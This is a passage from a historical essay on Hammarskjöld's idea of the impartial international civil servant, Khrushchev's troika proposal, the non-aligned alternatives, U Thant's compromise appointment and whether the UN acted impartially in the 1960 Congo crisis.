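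Hammarskjöld was less content with this arrangement than he sounded at Oxford. Stein quotes him telling the Security Council in December 1960 that the advisory committee's members did not "carry any formal responsibility" for policy in the Congo. He asked the Council to consider ways for member states to take their share of that responsibility from day to day, but ruled out the "stultifying control of a parliamentary body". His suggestion went some way towards what Khrushchev wanted, but without a veto for each group.

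The lecture also discusses jobs and contracts. A diplomat on loan to the UN for a year or two knows that his ministry at home will decide his next post. Hammarskjöld was willing to have some staff on such terms, but feared for the staff's independence if they made up more than about a third of the total. He also recalled 1952 and 1953, when American authorities investigated the loyalty of Americans in the Secretariat. The Secretary-General refused to dismiss people on a government's suspicion alone, because that would have amounted to taking instructions from it.

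These protections deserve more weight than accounts of the lecture usually give them, because outsiders can check who pays an official, who can dismiss him and where he will work next, but cannot inspect his conscience. The protections also show that Hammarskjöld was asking the Soviet Union to rely on more than officials' good character.

### "No neutral man"

Even after all these steps, Hammarskjöld said, officials would still have enough discretion to be accused of bias. What remained, he said, was a question of integrity, or "if you please, a question of conscience". An official need not be a "neuter" without sympathies or ideals, but he must know what his sympathies are, watch himself strictly and keep them from influencing what he does. Every judge, Hammarskjöld suggested, is under the same obligation.

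At a press conference on 12 June 1961, Hammarskjöld gave a shorter version of his argument: "there is no neutral man, but there is, if you have integrity, neutral action". He accepted Khrushchev's statement to Lippmann that no man is neutral, but rejected the conclusion Lippmann had drawn from it. This was a small concession, since he had already said at Oxford that officials have sympathies.

He added, however, that neutral action comes from "the right kind of man". A great deal now depended on the official's character, which Hammarskjöld had treated as unimportant in October. In the introduction to his last annual report, dated August 1961, he wrote instead that anyone of integrity who is free from undue pressure can "readily" act in an international spirit, whatever his own views.

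The August version is easier to defend. If the job needs a rare kind of person, the five permanent members have to bargain to find one every time the post falls vacant, and the troika starts to look like a sensible precaution in case they fail. But if ordinary honesty is enough once the official is protected from pressure, the UN can work on that protection. "Readily" is too optimistic, though, and doesn't fit with the strict self-observation Hammarskjöld had asked for at Oxford, which is the weakest part of his case.

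### Watching oneself for bias

Hammarskjöld said at Oxford that an official has done his duty if he "knows himself to be free" from personal influences and follows only the common rules. But an official who is biased without realising it will also believe he is free of them. Other people therefore cannot treat his confidence as evidence of impartiality, and it may make things worse if he stops looking for his own biases.

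Hammarskjöld could hardly have failed to notice that he was fond of Sweden or that Khrushchev annoyed him, but a belief that feels like plain good sense is much harder to notice. Hammarskjöld's father had been prime minister of Sweden and president of the International Law Association, and his brother Åke had been the registrar and then a judge of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the League-era world court, as Schachter notes. Someone from such a family might well think of legality and public order as common ground between opponents, while a revolutionary may see them as the other side's weapons.

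Khrushchev had made this point when he said that each group of states had its own code of ethics. Hammarskjöld's reply does not really answer it. An official who sets aside his preference for one politician over another still needs some ideas about what counts as a fair procedure in order to decide anything. At best he can take those ideas from rules that every state has accepted, so the argument again depends on how much those rules settle.

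An official who watches himself for bias can also overcorrect and become biased the other way. If he knows he likes one side, he may rule against it in close cases to prove that he is fair.

Other people can catch some of what he misses. Corell (2009), in *The Need for the Rule of Law in International Affairs*, defends Hammarskjöld's lecture, but also concludes from a decade as the UN's chief lawyer under two Secretaries-General that a Secretary-General needs critical advisers. Corell says the advisers he himself trusted most were the ones who questioned his ideas and made him think again. This helps only if some of the advisers start from different assumptions. A group of Swedish lawyers would not have told Hammarskjöld much about how the Congo looked from Moscow or Accra. That is a reason to include Soviet and African officials among the advisers, but not to let any one of them stop the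 Secretary-General from acting.

### How far he resembled a judge

If having opinions made impartial decisions impossible, no court could be impartial. A strict Marxist might have accepted that, since Soviet legal theory treated courts as instruments of the ruling class. But the Soviet government had helped to propose Article 100 and had a judge on the International Court of Justice, so in practice it did not treat international impartiality as impossible.

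A national judge has backing that Hammarskjöld often lacked on the hardest questions, which weakens the comparison. The judge works under a legislature that can change a bad law, and usually under a higher court that can reverse a bad ruling. Hammarskjöld had stressed how much British civil servants relied on such backing, but he did not mention it when he compared himself to a judge.

A judge also normally hears both sides, gives reasons and rules on past events. Hammarskjöld had to decide what troops should do during the fighting, sometimes on information he could not publish. He interpreted the mandate, gathered the facts and gave the orders, three jobs that countries with independent courts try hard to keep separate.

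The International Court of Justice is a closer comparison, because it has no world legislature behind it and nobody can appeal against its judgments. But states accepted the court only with precautions. Its fifteen judges decide by majority, and it can hear a dispute between states only if they have consented to its jurisdiction. A state that has no judge of its own nationality on the bench may choose one to sit in its case, so each side can have a judge of its own, with one vote and no veto. This rule makes Khrushchev's wish for representation look less eccentric, but not his demand for a veto.

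The comparison with judges therefore supports only part of Hammarskjöld's case. It shows that a person with loyalties can decide impartially, but Hammarskjöld also needed to show that it is safe to let one such person decide alone when nobody can correct him.

### Integrity as the losing side sees it

Near the end of the lecture, Hammarskjöld said that if respect for law and truth brings an official into conflict with some interest, the conflict is "a sign of his neutrality". Corell similarly suggests that when a Secretary-General has a row with a major power, governments should ask whether it is a sign of health. Sometimes it is, but biased officials have rows too. The Soviet Union would have been angry in 1960 whether Hammarskjöld was upholding the law or favouring the Americans.

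A record of disputes with all sides is somewhat better evidence of impartiality. Hammarskjöld told the Assembly in October that he had resisted big powers before, "in many directions", and his disagreements with France and the United States support that claim. But counting disputes doesn't measure impartiality. If one state breaks the rules twice as often as another, an impartial official should clash with it more often. An official who made sure to clash with both equally would be too lenient with the state that broke the rules more.

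People who worked with Hammarskjöld could form a reasonable opinion of his integrity by watching him handle one crisis after another. Brian Urquhart, who served under him and later wrote his biography, calls his honesty and integrity "absolute" in *Character Sketches*. The Soviet delegation saw only his decisions, reports and speeches, and had no particular reason to believe his friends.

A government that lost out from one of Hammarskjöld's decisions could check his reasoning. It could ask which rule he had relied on, whether he had announced the rule before he knew whom it would favour, and whether he had applied it the same way last time. Some of his habits made this possible, such as stating his principles in advance and reporting to the Council. His private talks with the missions made it harder, because a government that was not in the room could not know what another ambassador had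 asked for or been promised. Such talks are useful because diplomats will say things in private that they would never say in public, but an official who relies on them is less able to prove that he was fair.

### Trust

Hammarskjöld had a good answer to the claim that every official is bound to be biased, but he said much less about why a government should trust an official it suspects.

He could have pointed out that the Soviet Union had once trusted a single Secretary-General. In 1946 the first Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, told the Security Council that he might make his own inquiries into a dispute over Greece if it rejected an American proposal. The Soviet delegate replied that Lie was right to raise the question and that the Secretary-General "must act". In October 1956, during the Suez crisis, another Soviet delegate announced that his government had confidence in Hammarskjöld. Both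 statements, which Stein quotes, count against the idea that no communist state could trust a single Secretary-General. But a state can change its mind for good reasons, and Khrushchev would have said that events in the Congo had given him such reasons.

Most other governments trusted Hammarskjöld. In April 1961 the Assembly voted separately on whether to keep the words "by the Secretary-General" in a resolution on the Congo, and delegates treated it as a vote of confidence. Stein gives the result as 83 to 11, with 5 abstentions. The previous October, Hammarskjöld had told the delegates that all of them were his judges and that no single party could claim that authority, and by that standard he won easily.

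Khrushchev, however, wanted a guarantee for each group, including one that could expect to lose such votes. He had never asked for an official whom most governments trusted. Hammarskjöld recognised at Oxford that people who doubted an official's neutrality might want "special constitutional controls" over him, inside or outside the Secretariat, but he did not explain which of the possible controls would do harm. His only argument to the Assembly against the troika itself had been his "firm conviction based on broad experience" that it would make an effective executive impossible.

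Hammarskjöld also did not discuss in the lecture who would command an international force in a disarmed world, the question on which Khrushchev's case was strongest. In October he had told the big powers that they did not need the UN for their protection. After general disarmament, however, they would need it as much as everyone else.

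## The non-aligned case: keep one executive but widen the advice around him

Khrushchev's plan required amending the Charter. Under Article 108, that takes two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so the United States could have blocked the troika by itself. But if the states that had joined neither alliance, soon known as the non-aligned countries, had turned against Hammarskjöld, the Soviet Union would have led a large part of the Assembly instead of a small bloc. Many of them were as angry about the Congo as Khrushchev was, but their leading spokesmen still wanted a single Secretary-General, with a wider range of people advising him.

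### Nehru's two objections

Jawaharlal Nehru, the prime minister of India, addressed the Assembly on the morning of 3 October 1960, after Khrushchev and King Hussein. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, he accepted a good part of the Soviet complaint. He said the organisation's structure had been "weighted in favour of Europe and the Americas" from the start and was more unbalanced now that so many Asian and African countries had joined.

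He rejected Khrushchev's remedy for two reasons. The Congo operation required frequent, rapid decisions, which an executive that "pulls in different directions" could not make, and amending the Charter during the Cold War would start new quarrels. He thought the UN could adapt its machinery without amending the Charter, and he invited Hammarskjöld to consider how.

Nehru's main argument for a single executive was about speed. He did not claim that Hammarskjöld was impartial, or that any one man could be, so his argument holds even if Khrushchev was right about human nature. But a single executive can also act quickly on behalf of one side. As a safeguard, Nehru wanted the Assembly or the Council to lay down the broad policy and the executive to act within it. This works only when the policy is clear, and the July mandate for the Congo was unclear.

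On disarmament he came closer to Khrushchev. He suggested that several special commissions under the UN might take on the new responsibilities that disarmament would bring. He didn't say who would sit on them or how they would decide, but he was not proposing to leave everything to the Secretary-General.

Nehru explained his position further to the Indian parliament on 23 February 1961, nine days after Moscow stopped recognising Hammarskjöld. According to the Parliament of India's *Oral Answers* (1961), he had informally suggested in New York that there might be deputies or assistants under one head. He saw "some substance" in the criticism of the UN because he thought its staff had to reflect the world as it was. He said deputies would not require a revision of the Charter, and that attempting one in the current atmosphere "may crack up the whole thing". India had no plans to make a formal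 proposal.

When a member asked how many Indians held senior UN posts, Nehru said that a man could hold an important position and still be unable to influence policy. Soviet officials in the Secretariat would soon be in a similar position.

### Ghana and the other critics

Kwame Nkrumah, the president of Ghana, criticized the Congo operation more harshly. In the UN General Assembly's *General debate* on 23 September, just before Khrushchev proposed the troika, he argued that the UN could not preserve law and order while staying "neutral between the legal authorities and the law breakers". Ghana had sent soldiers to help Lumumba's government, and the UN had used them to keep Lumumba away from his own radio station.

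Yet Nkrumah called these difficulties "growing pains", said it would be wrong to blame the Security Council or any senior official, and thanked Hammarskjöld for the way he had handled a very difficult task. Nkrumah wanted to change who served under Hammarskjöld and what orders they had. African states with troops in the Congo would supply the whole UN command, which would have clear instructions to support the elected government. A committee of African states would supervise financial and technical aid. This would have left Hammarskjöld with less discretion and given the states nearest the crisis a larger role. It would also have committed the UN to the side Nkrumah thought lawful in a constitutional dispute.

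He also suggested that teams drawn only from small uncommitted nations should inspect nuclear disarmament, and said this would eliminate all suspicion. The Soviet government had less faith in neutral inspectors than he did, though he was one of the best-known neutral leaders. Khrushchev told Lippmann the next spring that there were no neutral men.

Other governments shared Khrushchev's dissatisfaction with the UN but did not want a three-man executive. Khrushchev claimed that President Sukarno of Indonesia agreed with him that the UN's organs were out of date. In his talk with Khrushchev, Nasser blamed the mandate and the people carrying it out. The king of Nepal told the first summit of non-aligned countries, at Belgrade in September 1961, that a three-man executive was unworkable.

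### The expert review

The proposal for three deputies, one from each group of states, reached Hammarskjöld through a committee of experts. The General Assembly had asked for the committee in December 1959, before the Congo crisis, to make the Secretariat cheaper and more efficient. By the spring of 1961 the committee had eight members and was arguing about the troika.

In a confidential paper he wrote as the American member, *General Considerations on Work and Organization of Secretariat*, Goodrich (1961) asked whether the idea of a politically neutral civil service needed revising now that the UN's members differed so much in ideology and culture. He also wanted the Secretary-General to have political guidance and support, so that he could do his job without attracting attacks that damaged the office.

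The Soviet member wanted three heads and an equal share of staff posts at every level for each of the three groups. He also complained that Hammarskjöld's office handled political questions that belonged to the Department of Political and Security Council Affairs. Soviet nationals had headed that department since the UN's early days, so Moscow had a post with an impressive title while much of the important work went on elsewhere. The other experts replied that having three heads would require revising the Charter, which they had no power to consider.

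They did agree that the existing arrangement was bad. About thirty senior officials reported directly to the Secretary-General, more than most people could manage. In its drafts of 25 April, which are in the same file as Goodrich's paper, the committee suggested seven or eight departments, each under a Deputy Secretary-General who would also advise the Secretary-General daily. He would choose these deputies, and their contracts would end with his term. This met Drummond's objection to the deputies proposed in 1945.

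C. S. Venkatachar, the Indian member, hoped the Secretary-General would have colleagues who would not "be dwarfed by him as his subordinates". He wanted to dispel the "illusion" that one person held all the power at headquarters. In its revised draft, the committee instead called this an impression "based on the provisions of the Charter". That is closer to the truth, because the Charter does give the Secretary-General the final word within the Secretariat, and advisers cannot change that unless he lets them.

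The experts were nervous about putting a great power's national in charge of the most sensitive work. They wrote that until relations among the permanent members improved, the Secretary-General should personally oversee political missions, unless the deputy for political affairs came from a country that was not a permanent member. This partly supports Khrushchev's suspicion of officials from the opposing camp. But the experts' solution was to find someone from outside those five countries, which makes sense only if such a person can be trusted.

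Three former presidents of the Assembly, who had also reviewed the top posts, warned that a group of three senior officials "would tend to become a directorate of three". Their report appeared on 14 June as an annex to the experts' final report, the United Nations' *Review of the activities and organization of the Secretariat* (1961). The experts from Ghana, the United Arab Republic and India nevertheless proposed three deputies to represent "the main political trends in the world today", as The Press' *Plans For Changed U.N. Administration* (1961) reported.

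### Hammarskjöld's plan of July 1961

Hammarskjöld had already removed a representative layer from the Secretariat. In the UN General Assembly's *Organization of the Secretariat* (1953), he explained that the founders had meant the first Assistant Secretaries-General to be broadly representative of the members and to deal with particular countries or groups on the Secretary-General's behalf. Since then, governments had opened permanent missions in New York and could talk to him directly. He therefore proposed Under-Secretaries with mainly administrative duties, who would take on political work only when he delegated it. His predecessor, Lie, had planned for three deputies, each with a group of departments, who would have divided the work by subject rather than by bloc. Hammarskjöld rejected that plan because another layer might slow everything down.

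On 3 July 1961 Hammarskjöld rejected both the troika and the three bloc deputies. He objected that the deputies would conflict with the Charter and with the rule of wide geographical recruitment, and that nobody could justify them "on grounds of equity". Three equal posts would have given the small socialist group as much weight at the top as the dozens of countries outside both alliances.

He offered instead to divide the senior officials into five Assistant Secretaries-General with political responsibilities and nine with administrative ones. Of the five political posts, one would go to an American, one to a Soviet citizen, and three to people from countries outside any power bloc.

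The Press presented this as a rejection of the Soviet demands, but Hammarskjöld had also made a concession by reserving political posts for the two superpowers by name. A few weeks earlier, he had told his Oxford audience that ideologies had no claim to a share of posts. He refused to give the blocs equality or any power over his decisions. The non-aligned countries would have held three of the five political posts, compared with one of three under Khrushchev's plan. The Assembly was due to take up his recommendations in September, but he died on the eve of the session.

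### The search for a successor

According to The Press' *Soviet Plans For New U.N. Chief* (1961), Soviet diplomats told some African and Asian delegations in March 1961 that they would not press for the troika if an African or Asian neutralist replaced Hammarskjöld. They indicated that Mongi Slim of Tunisia, Rajeshwar Dayal of India or Ali Sastroamidjojo of Indonesia would be acceptable. The report relied on unnamed sources, and in June Khrushchev told Kennedy that the troika was not negotiable. If the sources were right, the Soviet government was willing to set aside its claim that no official could be impartial in exchange for Hammarskjöld's removal.

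The Soviet position hardened at first after Hammarskjöld's death. George Ball, in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs (Ball)*, told Kennedy that a regular appointment under Article 97 "will not be possible". Moscow had announced that it would accept nobody as Secretary-General, not even Georgy Arkadev, the senior Soviet official in the Secretariat.

The United States and Britain tried to get round the veto by arguing that the Assembly could appoint an interim head without waiting for the Security Council, as *East-West Deadlock On U.N. Secretariat Issue* reported. The Charter does not mention an interim head, which left room for the argument, but the argument also suited the side that had the votes in the Assembly. The Western powers were bending the appointment procedure to preserve a single office that the Soviet Union wanted to weaken while leaving the procedure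 unchanged.

On the night of 1 October the Soviet delegation published a compromise. One man would run the Secretariat until April 1963, when Hammarskjöld's term would have ended. He would have three deputies from the existing staff: a Soviet citizen, an American, and someone from Asia or Africa. *Soviet 'Troika' Plan Dropped* (The Press, 1961) named the likely deputies as Arkadev, Ralph Bunche of the United States and Chakravarthi Narasimhan of India. None would have a veto, but the head "must seek to achieve mutual agreement" with them on major questions.

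American delegates said privately, and with reason, that this last duty might turn into a veto. If the Soviet deputy disagreed, the head would have to keep seeking agreement, and nobody had said for how long. In a crisis like the Congo, a delay of a few days could decide the outcome. If the head went ahead anyway, Moscow could declare that he had broken the terms of his appointment and refuse to recognise the decision.

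Time reported that Kennedy gave Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, a copy of a Russian fable in which a swan, a pike and a crayfish try to pull a cart and get nowhere. By the magazine's account, the Russians still wanted three assistants whom the Secretary-General would have to consult on every issue, while the Americans would accept five whom he would not have to consult. Mexico, Argentina and Venezuela had been promoting five assistants, one each from the Soviet bloc, the West, Africa, Asia and Latin America.

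Whether there were three assistants or five mattered, though less than the duty to consult them. With three, each assistant looks like a bloc's representative. A larger group makes it harder to treat one assistant's objection as that of a third of the world. The number kept growing, and by the last stage of the talks *Stalemate on U.N. Post* mentioned seven or more.

### U Thant's terms

They settled on U Thant, a former schoolmaster and civil servant who had represented Burma at the UN since 1957. He had attacked the troika as a device to weaken the UN. According to the United Nations' *U Thant*, a history of his time in office, Boland took Thant to meet Gromyko, who said that Moscow would not insist on the troika if the Secretary-General came from a non-Western country.

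The bargaining then moved to Thant's advisers. Soviet diplomats wanted the Security Council to agree on how many he would have and even on their names. Thant refused to let any government dictate his appointments. When France pressed him to make a French official his chief of staff, he replied that the French were free to veto his own appointment. The Soviet Union eventually dropped its demand, and Thant kept the right to choose his senior staff after "consultations" with everyone.

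The Security Council recommended him without debate on 3 November, and the Assembly unanimously appointed him acting Secretary-General the same day, for a term running only to 10 April 1963. The oath in the UN General Assembly's *1046th Plenary Meeting* (1961) bound him not to "seek or accept instructions" from any government, so the rule in Article 100 remained unchanged.

The Soviet Union gave up the three heads, the veto, the duty to reach agreement and the Council's control over advisers. In return it got a Secretary-General from outside the West and a second chance to veto him after seventeen months, a term even shorter than the three years that the delegates at San Francisco had rejected. The United States gave up on bypassing the Security Council and accepted that the Secretary-General would announce a politically balanced set of advisers. Thant conceded almost none of the office's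 powers. The non-aligned countries did best, since they kept the single executive they wanted and one of their own diplomats got the job.

Thant named Bunche and Arkadev as principal advisers in his acceptance speech, and in December he announced a list of eight. Besides Bunche, an American, and Arkadev, a Soviet citizen, it included advisers from Brazil, Czechoslovakia, France, India, Nigeria and the United Arab Republic. The range of countries was about as broad as Nehru could have wanted. The advisers met about once a month, and within a year Thant quietly let the meetings lapse. The United Nations history calls the arrangement a sop to political pressure.

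In practice Thant relied on Bunche, Narasimhan, and José Rolz-Bennett of Guatemala. He had widened his circle of advisers, but not to include the states that had complained most. In 1966, when Thant's next term was under discussion, Soviet diplomats asked for an advisory board of those three men plus Aleksei Nesterenko, the Soviet head of the political department. They protested that Nesterenko was never brought up to the 38th floor, where the Secretary-General worked. He had the kind of position Nehru had described, senior in title but with little part in decisions. Thant told the diplomats that if they had a better candidate for Secretary-General, they should propose him.

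So the compromise of 1961 never really tested whether a Secretary-General could work closely with advisers from all three groups. Thant held the meetings as a formality and made his decisions elsewhere. Moscow tolerated this, probably because it trusted him more than it had trusted Hammarskjöld. Khrushchev came away from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 thinking that Thant was probably the best Secretary-General he could get, and that November the Soviet Union dropped its objections to giving him a full term.

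### Sharing out the senior posts

The governments went on competing for posts inside the Secretariat. In 1962 Moscow gave Thant a list of eighty positions it wanted for Soviet citizens and proposed short-term contracts for the whole staff. People on such contracts go home sooner and have more reason to keep their governments happy. The proposal would therefore have brought the staff closer to Khrushchev's idea of representatives without changing the Charter. Thant answered that he would protect the career service and change its composition only as people left.

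Over the following decades the five permanent members came to treat certain senior posts as theirs. The allocation has shifted from time to time, but for most of António Guterres's years in office, which began in 2017, an American ran political affairs, a Frenchman peacekeeping, a Briton humanitarian relief, a Chinese diplomat economic and social affairs, and a Russian counter-terrorism. The General Assembly had resolved in 1992 that, as a general rule, no one should succeed a compatriot in a senior post and no state or group of states should monopolise one, but the permanent members have largely ignored the resolution.

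This arrangement keeps one part of the Soviet idea, that powerful states should have their own people near the top, but omits the rest of what Khrushchev wanted. Each of these officials runs a department and has no formal power to stop the others, and the Secretary-General can overrule any of them. The posts also go to five individual states rather than three groups, and the non-aligned countries have no comparable claim. The arrangement is closer to the League's organisation chart of 1919, with its Dutch lawyer and its English economist, than to the troika.

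A share of the posts can still affect decisions. The head of peacekeeping drafts the options that reach the Secretary-General and can block one without a veto by leaving it out. How much this matters depends on whether the official works for the UN or for the government that nominated him, and on how freely the Secretary-General could have chosen someone else.

A Secretary-General has the least freedom before taking office. Anyone hoping to succeed Guterres in 2026 needs the consent of the same five governments that expect the posts, and so has a reason to accommodate them. Thant got full control over his senior appointments in 1966, but he had left everyone unsure whether he wanted another term. That gave him leverage that a candidate who has spent a year campaigning for the job does not have.

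## Did the United Nations act impartially in the Congo?

Khrushchev, Hammarskjöld and Nehru all used the Congo operation as evidence, and governments have since opened records that none of them could cite. The operation could have been unfair in at least three ways. An official is partial in intent if he chooses a course because it will help one side. A decision he makes for honest reasons can still be partial in effect if it leaves one side much worse off. The Security Council's instructions may also have left no neutral course, so that anyone carrying them out would have favoured one side.

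### From the mutiny to Katanga

The Congolese army, the Force Publique, had about 25,000 African soldiers and no African officers. On 5 July 1960 its Belgian commander told the men that independence would change nothing for them, and they mutinied. Some attacked Europeans, and Keesing's Record of World Events (1960) describes a mass flight of Belgians to neighbouring countries. Belgium said it was sending troops to protect its citizens. Rajeshwar Dayal, an Indian diplomat, became Hammarskjöld's representative in the Congo on 8 September. He wrote in *First Progress Report to the Secretary-General* (1960) that the Belgian soldiers spread panic among the Africans, and that so many Europeans then fled that public services broke down.

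Moïse Tshombe, who led the provincial government of Katanga, declared secession on 11 July. President Kasavubu and Prime Minister Lumumba then asked the UN for troops to protect the country against Belgium, whose intervention they called aggression. Hammarskjöld presented the request to the Security Council mainly as a matter of restoring order, after which the Belgians could leave. On 17 July the Congolese leaders threatened to call in the Soviet Union if the UN could not get the Belgians out within two days.

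UN troops replaced the Belgians in five of the six provinces within weeks, but Tshombe's threats kept them out of Katanga until the Council declared on 9 August that they must enter. The Council added that the force must stay out of the country's internal conflicts and not "be used to influence the outcome" of any of them. Nine members, including the Soviet Union, voted for the resolution, and none voted against it.

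Hammarskjöld said the next day that he took this to mean the UN would neither help the central government subdue Katanga nor fly the government's officials and soldiers there against the province's wishes. It would not help Katanga against the central government either. Lumumba replied that the UN had come to assist his government and should not be neutral between it and rebels.

Lumumba and Hammarskjöld could each cite the Security Council. In July it had promised the government military assistance, and on 9 August it forbade the force to influence internal conflicts. But giving a government military help during a revolt influences the outcome, and so does withholding it. Tshombe had Belgian officers and weapons and needed only to be left alone, while Lumumba needed transport, so no reading of the two resolutions would have affected them equally. Hammarskjöld's reading was the more natural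 one after the August resolution, which he relied on and the Soviet Union had voted for.

The Soviet delegate answered that foreigners had inspired the secession, so it wasn't an internal conflict. Hammarskjöld half agreed in private. On 6 August he had reported to the Council that the difficulty did not lie in the Belgian attitude as Brussels had stated it to him. A day later he told Lodge, then the American ambassador to the UN, that the Belgian troops were the real issue, although he had decided to present it differently in writing, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission at the United Nations* (1960). Hammarskjöld had a reason for tact, since he wanted Belgium to leave without a fight. But the account he gave the Americans was franker than the one he gave the Council, and it supported Lumumba.

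When the UN and the United States would not give Lumumba planes, he accepted Soviet ones. He sent soldiers towards Katanga and into neighbouring Kasai, where another secession had begun. According to the UN record, Hammarskjöld told the Council on 9 September that some of these units had gone two months without pay, had no food and were looting from civilians. He also reported that soldiers had killed defenceless people. Hammarskjöld had good humanitarian reasons to want this army grounded, and the Americans wanted it grounded because the planes were Soviet.

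### The airports and the radio station

On the evening of 5 September Kasavubu announced on the radio that he had dismissed Lumumba and appointed Joseph Ileo, the president of the Senate, in his place. Lumumba spoke on the radio three times that evening, declaring that Kasavubu was no longer head of state and calling on the people and the army to rise. During the night the UN closed every major airport to all traffic but its own, and the next day it shut the Leopoldville radio station.

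Andrew Cordier, Hammarskjöld's American executive assistant, gave the orders. He was running the mission for a few weeks after Ralph Bunche, Hammarskjöld's first representative there, left and before Dayal arrived. The State Department's *Telegram From the Mission at the United Nations* of 5 September records that Hammarskjöld met American diplomats in New York that evening. He showed them the only instruction he had sent Cordier since the news broke, which was simply that UN forces were already responsible for law and order. That left Cordier to decide what the responsibility required. Four days later Hammarskjöld told the Security Council that he took responsibility for what his representatives had done.

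As the Americans were leaving, a cable arrived from Cordier with three notes in which Kasavubu asked the UN to guard his home and office, keep order, and close all airfields in the country. Cordier therefore did what one of the two rivals wanted when he closed the airports that night.

Washington had wanted something similar a few days earlier, when Secretary of State Herter urged that the UN bring the Congo's airports under its control as far as possible, according to the *Telegram From the Department of State*. He worried most that Lumumba would use the Soviet planes to land soldiers in Katanga. Herter admitted that beyond some point people could legitimately accuse Hammarskjöld of interfering in Congolese affairs, but he hoped the size of the UN operation would be reason enough to control the airports.

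These requests don't prove that Cordier acted because of them. Dayal's report gives other grounds for closing the airports: a civil war had already begun in parts of the country, order was about to collapse in the capital, and hostile sections of the army might move against each other with UN troops in between. An official with no opinion of Lumumba might well have closed them too. Dayal credited the closure with soon halting the war in the provinces and checking the flow of arms into Katanga, which hurt Tshombe.

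Cordier's case for shutting the radio station was weaker. He argued that broadcasts might set off clashes too large for the UN force to handle, and there had been some casualties in demonstrations that day. The order applied to both rivals, and Kasavubu protested too when the UN would not let his spokesman on the air. But Kasavubu could still reach the capital by radio from Brazzaville, just across the river in another former colony, whose government was friendly to him. Lumumba, who was a much better speaker, had no comparable alternative.

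Within a week, the UN adopted a more even-handed rule. When it reopened the station on 12 September, it let all political leaders broadcast as long as they did not use the station against peace and public order, according to a United Nations (1960) report. Cordier could have tried that on 6 September, though the new rule nearly caused a battle on its second day. One of Lumumba's opponents came to the studio with three jeeps and a lorry full of gendarmes, and an aide of Lumumba's arrived with about forty men to arrest him.

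### Whom the closures helped

Closing the airport hurt Lumumba more than Kasavubu, because many of Lumumba's supporters were in Stanleyville, more than a thousand kilometres upriver, while Kasavubu's own people lived in and around the capital, Leopoldville. On 6 September Lumumba complained to the American ambassador, Clare Timberlake, that the UN had refused to let the plane of General Victor Lundula, the army commander, land at Leopoldville. Timberlake noted in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Congo to the Department of State* that Lundula had landed in Brazzaville and reached the capital anyway.

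Lumumba told Timberlake that the UN had been in the plot from the beginning. Asked for proof, he said he had only circumstantial evidence, and mentioned the airports and Ghanaian troops under a white officer who had tried to stop him from broadcasting. This evidence is weak, but the American telegram of 5 September includes something he did not know. Ileo had called on Cordier the night before the dismissal, and Hammarskjöld said he was sure Cordier had gathered from their talk that something was about to happen. Lumumba, by his own account, was taken completely by surprise. So Cordier had some warning of a move against the prime minister whose government the UN was there to assist, and apparently did not pass it on, though that is much less than taking part in a plot.

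Parliament met on 7 September, and the lower house voted 60 to 19 to cancel both dismissals. The next day the Senate voted 41 to 2 against Kasavubu's order, with 29 senators absent. Lumumba could not announce either result on the national radio. Kasavubu replied that his decisions did not need Parliament's approval.

On 9 September Hammarskjöld told the Security Council that Kasavubu had the legal right to dismiss the government. Lumumba's ministers protested, in an appeal that the United Nations circulated, that this statement was itself interference and contradicted Parliament's votes. They had a point, because Kasavubu's powers were exactly what the Congolese were fighting about, even though he had a respectable legal case, since two ministers had countersigned his order. Hammarskjöld did not have to give an opinion, and the one he gave favoured Kasavubu, whom the closures were already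 helping.

The UN reopened the airports on 12 and 13 September, but only to peaceful, civilian and humanitarian traffic. On the 14th Colonel Mobutu took power in the capital. Two days later Lumumba demanded that the UN help him fly in soldiers from Stanleyville. On the 18th Timberlake reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Congo to the Department of State* that Lumumba was complaining the UN had prevented this. The restriction thus lasted through the few days in which Lumumba might have reversed the coup.

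Dayal wrote soon afterwards that the mission had kept "strict neutrality" and avoided any action that could be interpreted, "even remotely", as influencing the political balance. Nobody in Leopoldville can have believed this about the mission's handling of the airports. He argued more defensibly in the next paragraph that UN actions would inevitably affect domestic politics, so each one had to be impartial and necessary to the mandate.

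The mission did refuse requests from Lumumba's enemies. On 15 September, soldiers at the army's main camp threatened Lumumba's life all day because their families had suffered in the Kasai fighting. Ghanaian UN troops held them off. That afternoon, Kasavubu and Ileo asked the UN to arrest him. Dayal refused and went to the camp himself to help get Lumumba out alive.

### What Hammarskjöld told the Americans

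The United States has published many of its Congo telegrams in the series *Foreign Relations of the United States*. They are the best evidence about Hammarskjöld's intentions, and parts of them count against his impartiality.

On 10 August Hammarskjöld and his adviser on Africa, Heinz Wieschhoff, briefed the American mission before Hammarskjöld left for the Congo. The State Department's *Telegram From the Mission at the United Nations* of that date describes his plan to publish an exchange of cables, which would help to keep Lumumba "tied down". Wieschhoff gave his personal view that a test of strength between Lumumba and his opponents might do no harm in the long run, because Lumumba would now lose. Hammarskjöld also explained that he had falsely told Nkrumah his plane would stop at Accra for only fifteen minutes, so that Nkrumah would come to the airport instead of inviting him to the palace.

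The conversation on 5 September was worse for the UN's claim to impartiality. Hammarskjöld read aloud from a secret cable in which Cordier recommended that the United States send an official to Leopoldville with some fanfare. Hammarskjöld did not endorse the idea, but that night he warned the Americans that bad timing might ruin "a good, new man who is at least anti-East if not pro-West", apparently meaning Ileo. He asked them to consult him before they acted.

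Hammarskjöld later said at Oxford that officials could have sympathies but could not act on them. Telling one superpower how to avoid damaging its preferred candidate in a constitutional dispute is acting on them. If Khrushchev had had this telegram when he spoke to the Assembly, he could have made his case by reading it aloud.

Hammarskjöld told the same diplomats that his main aim was to "explode" what the Soviets were up to, and that to do this the UN's hands had to be "absolutely clean". He therefore pressed the Belgians as well. He had just sent matching notes to Brussels and Moscow, asking Brussels about its officers in Katanga and Moscow about its aircrews. He was also protesting that 650 Belgian paratroopers were still at a base they had promised to leave. So even a plan aimed at the Soviet Union required some impartiality between the Soviets and Belgium, an ally of their opponents.

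The telegrams have their own bias, because diplomats like to report that an important man agrees with them. Hammarskjöld also had good reason to sound friendly, because he needed American money and aircraft. In August he flew to the Congo in a Boeing 707 lent by the American government, according to the United Nations' *Note to Correspondents* (1960). He may have flattered other governments too. The Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, called on him on 10 August, promised to send Soviet technicians through the UN and assured him of Moscow's support. But Hammarskjöld told the Americans about this the same day, and it is hard to imagine him reading Cordier's cables aloud to Kuznetsov.

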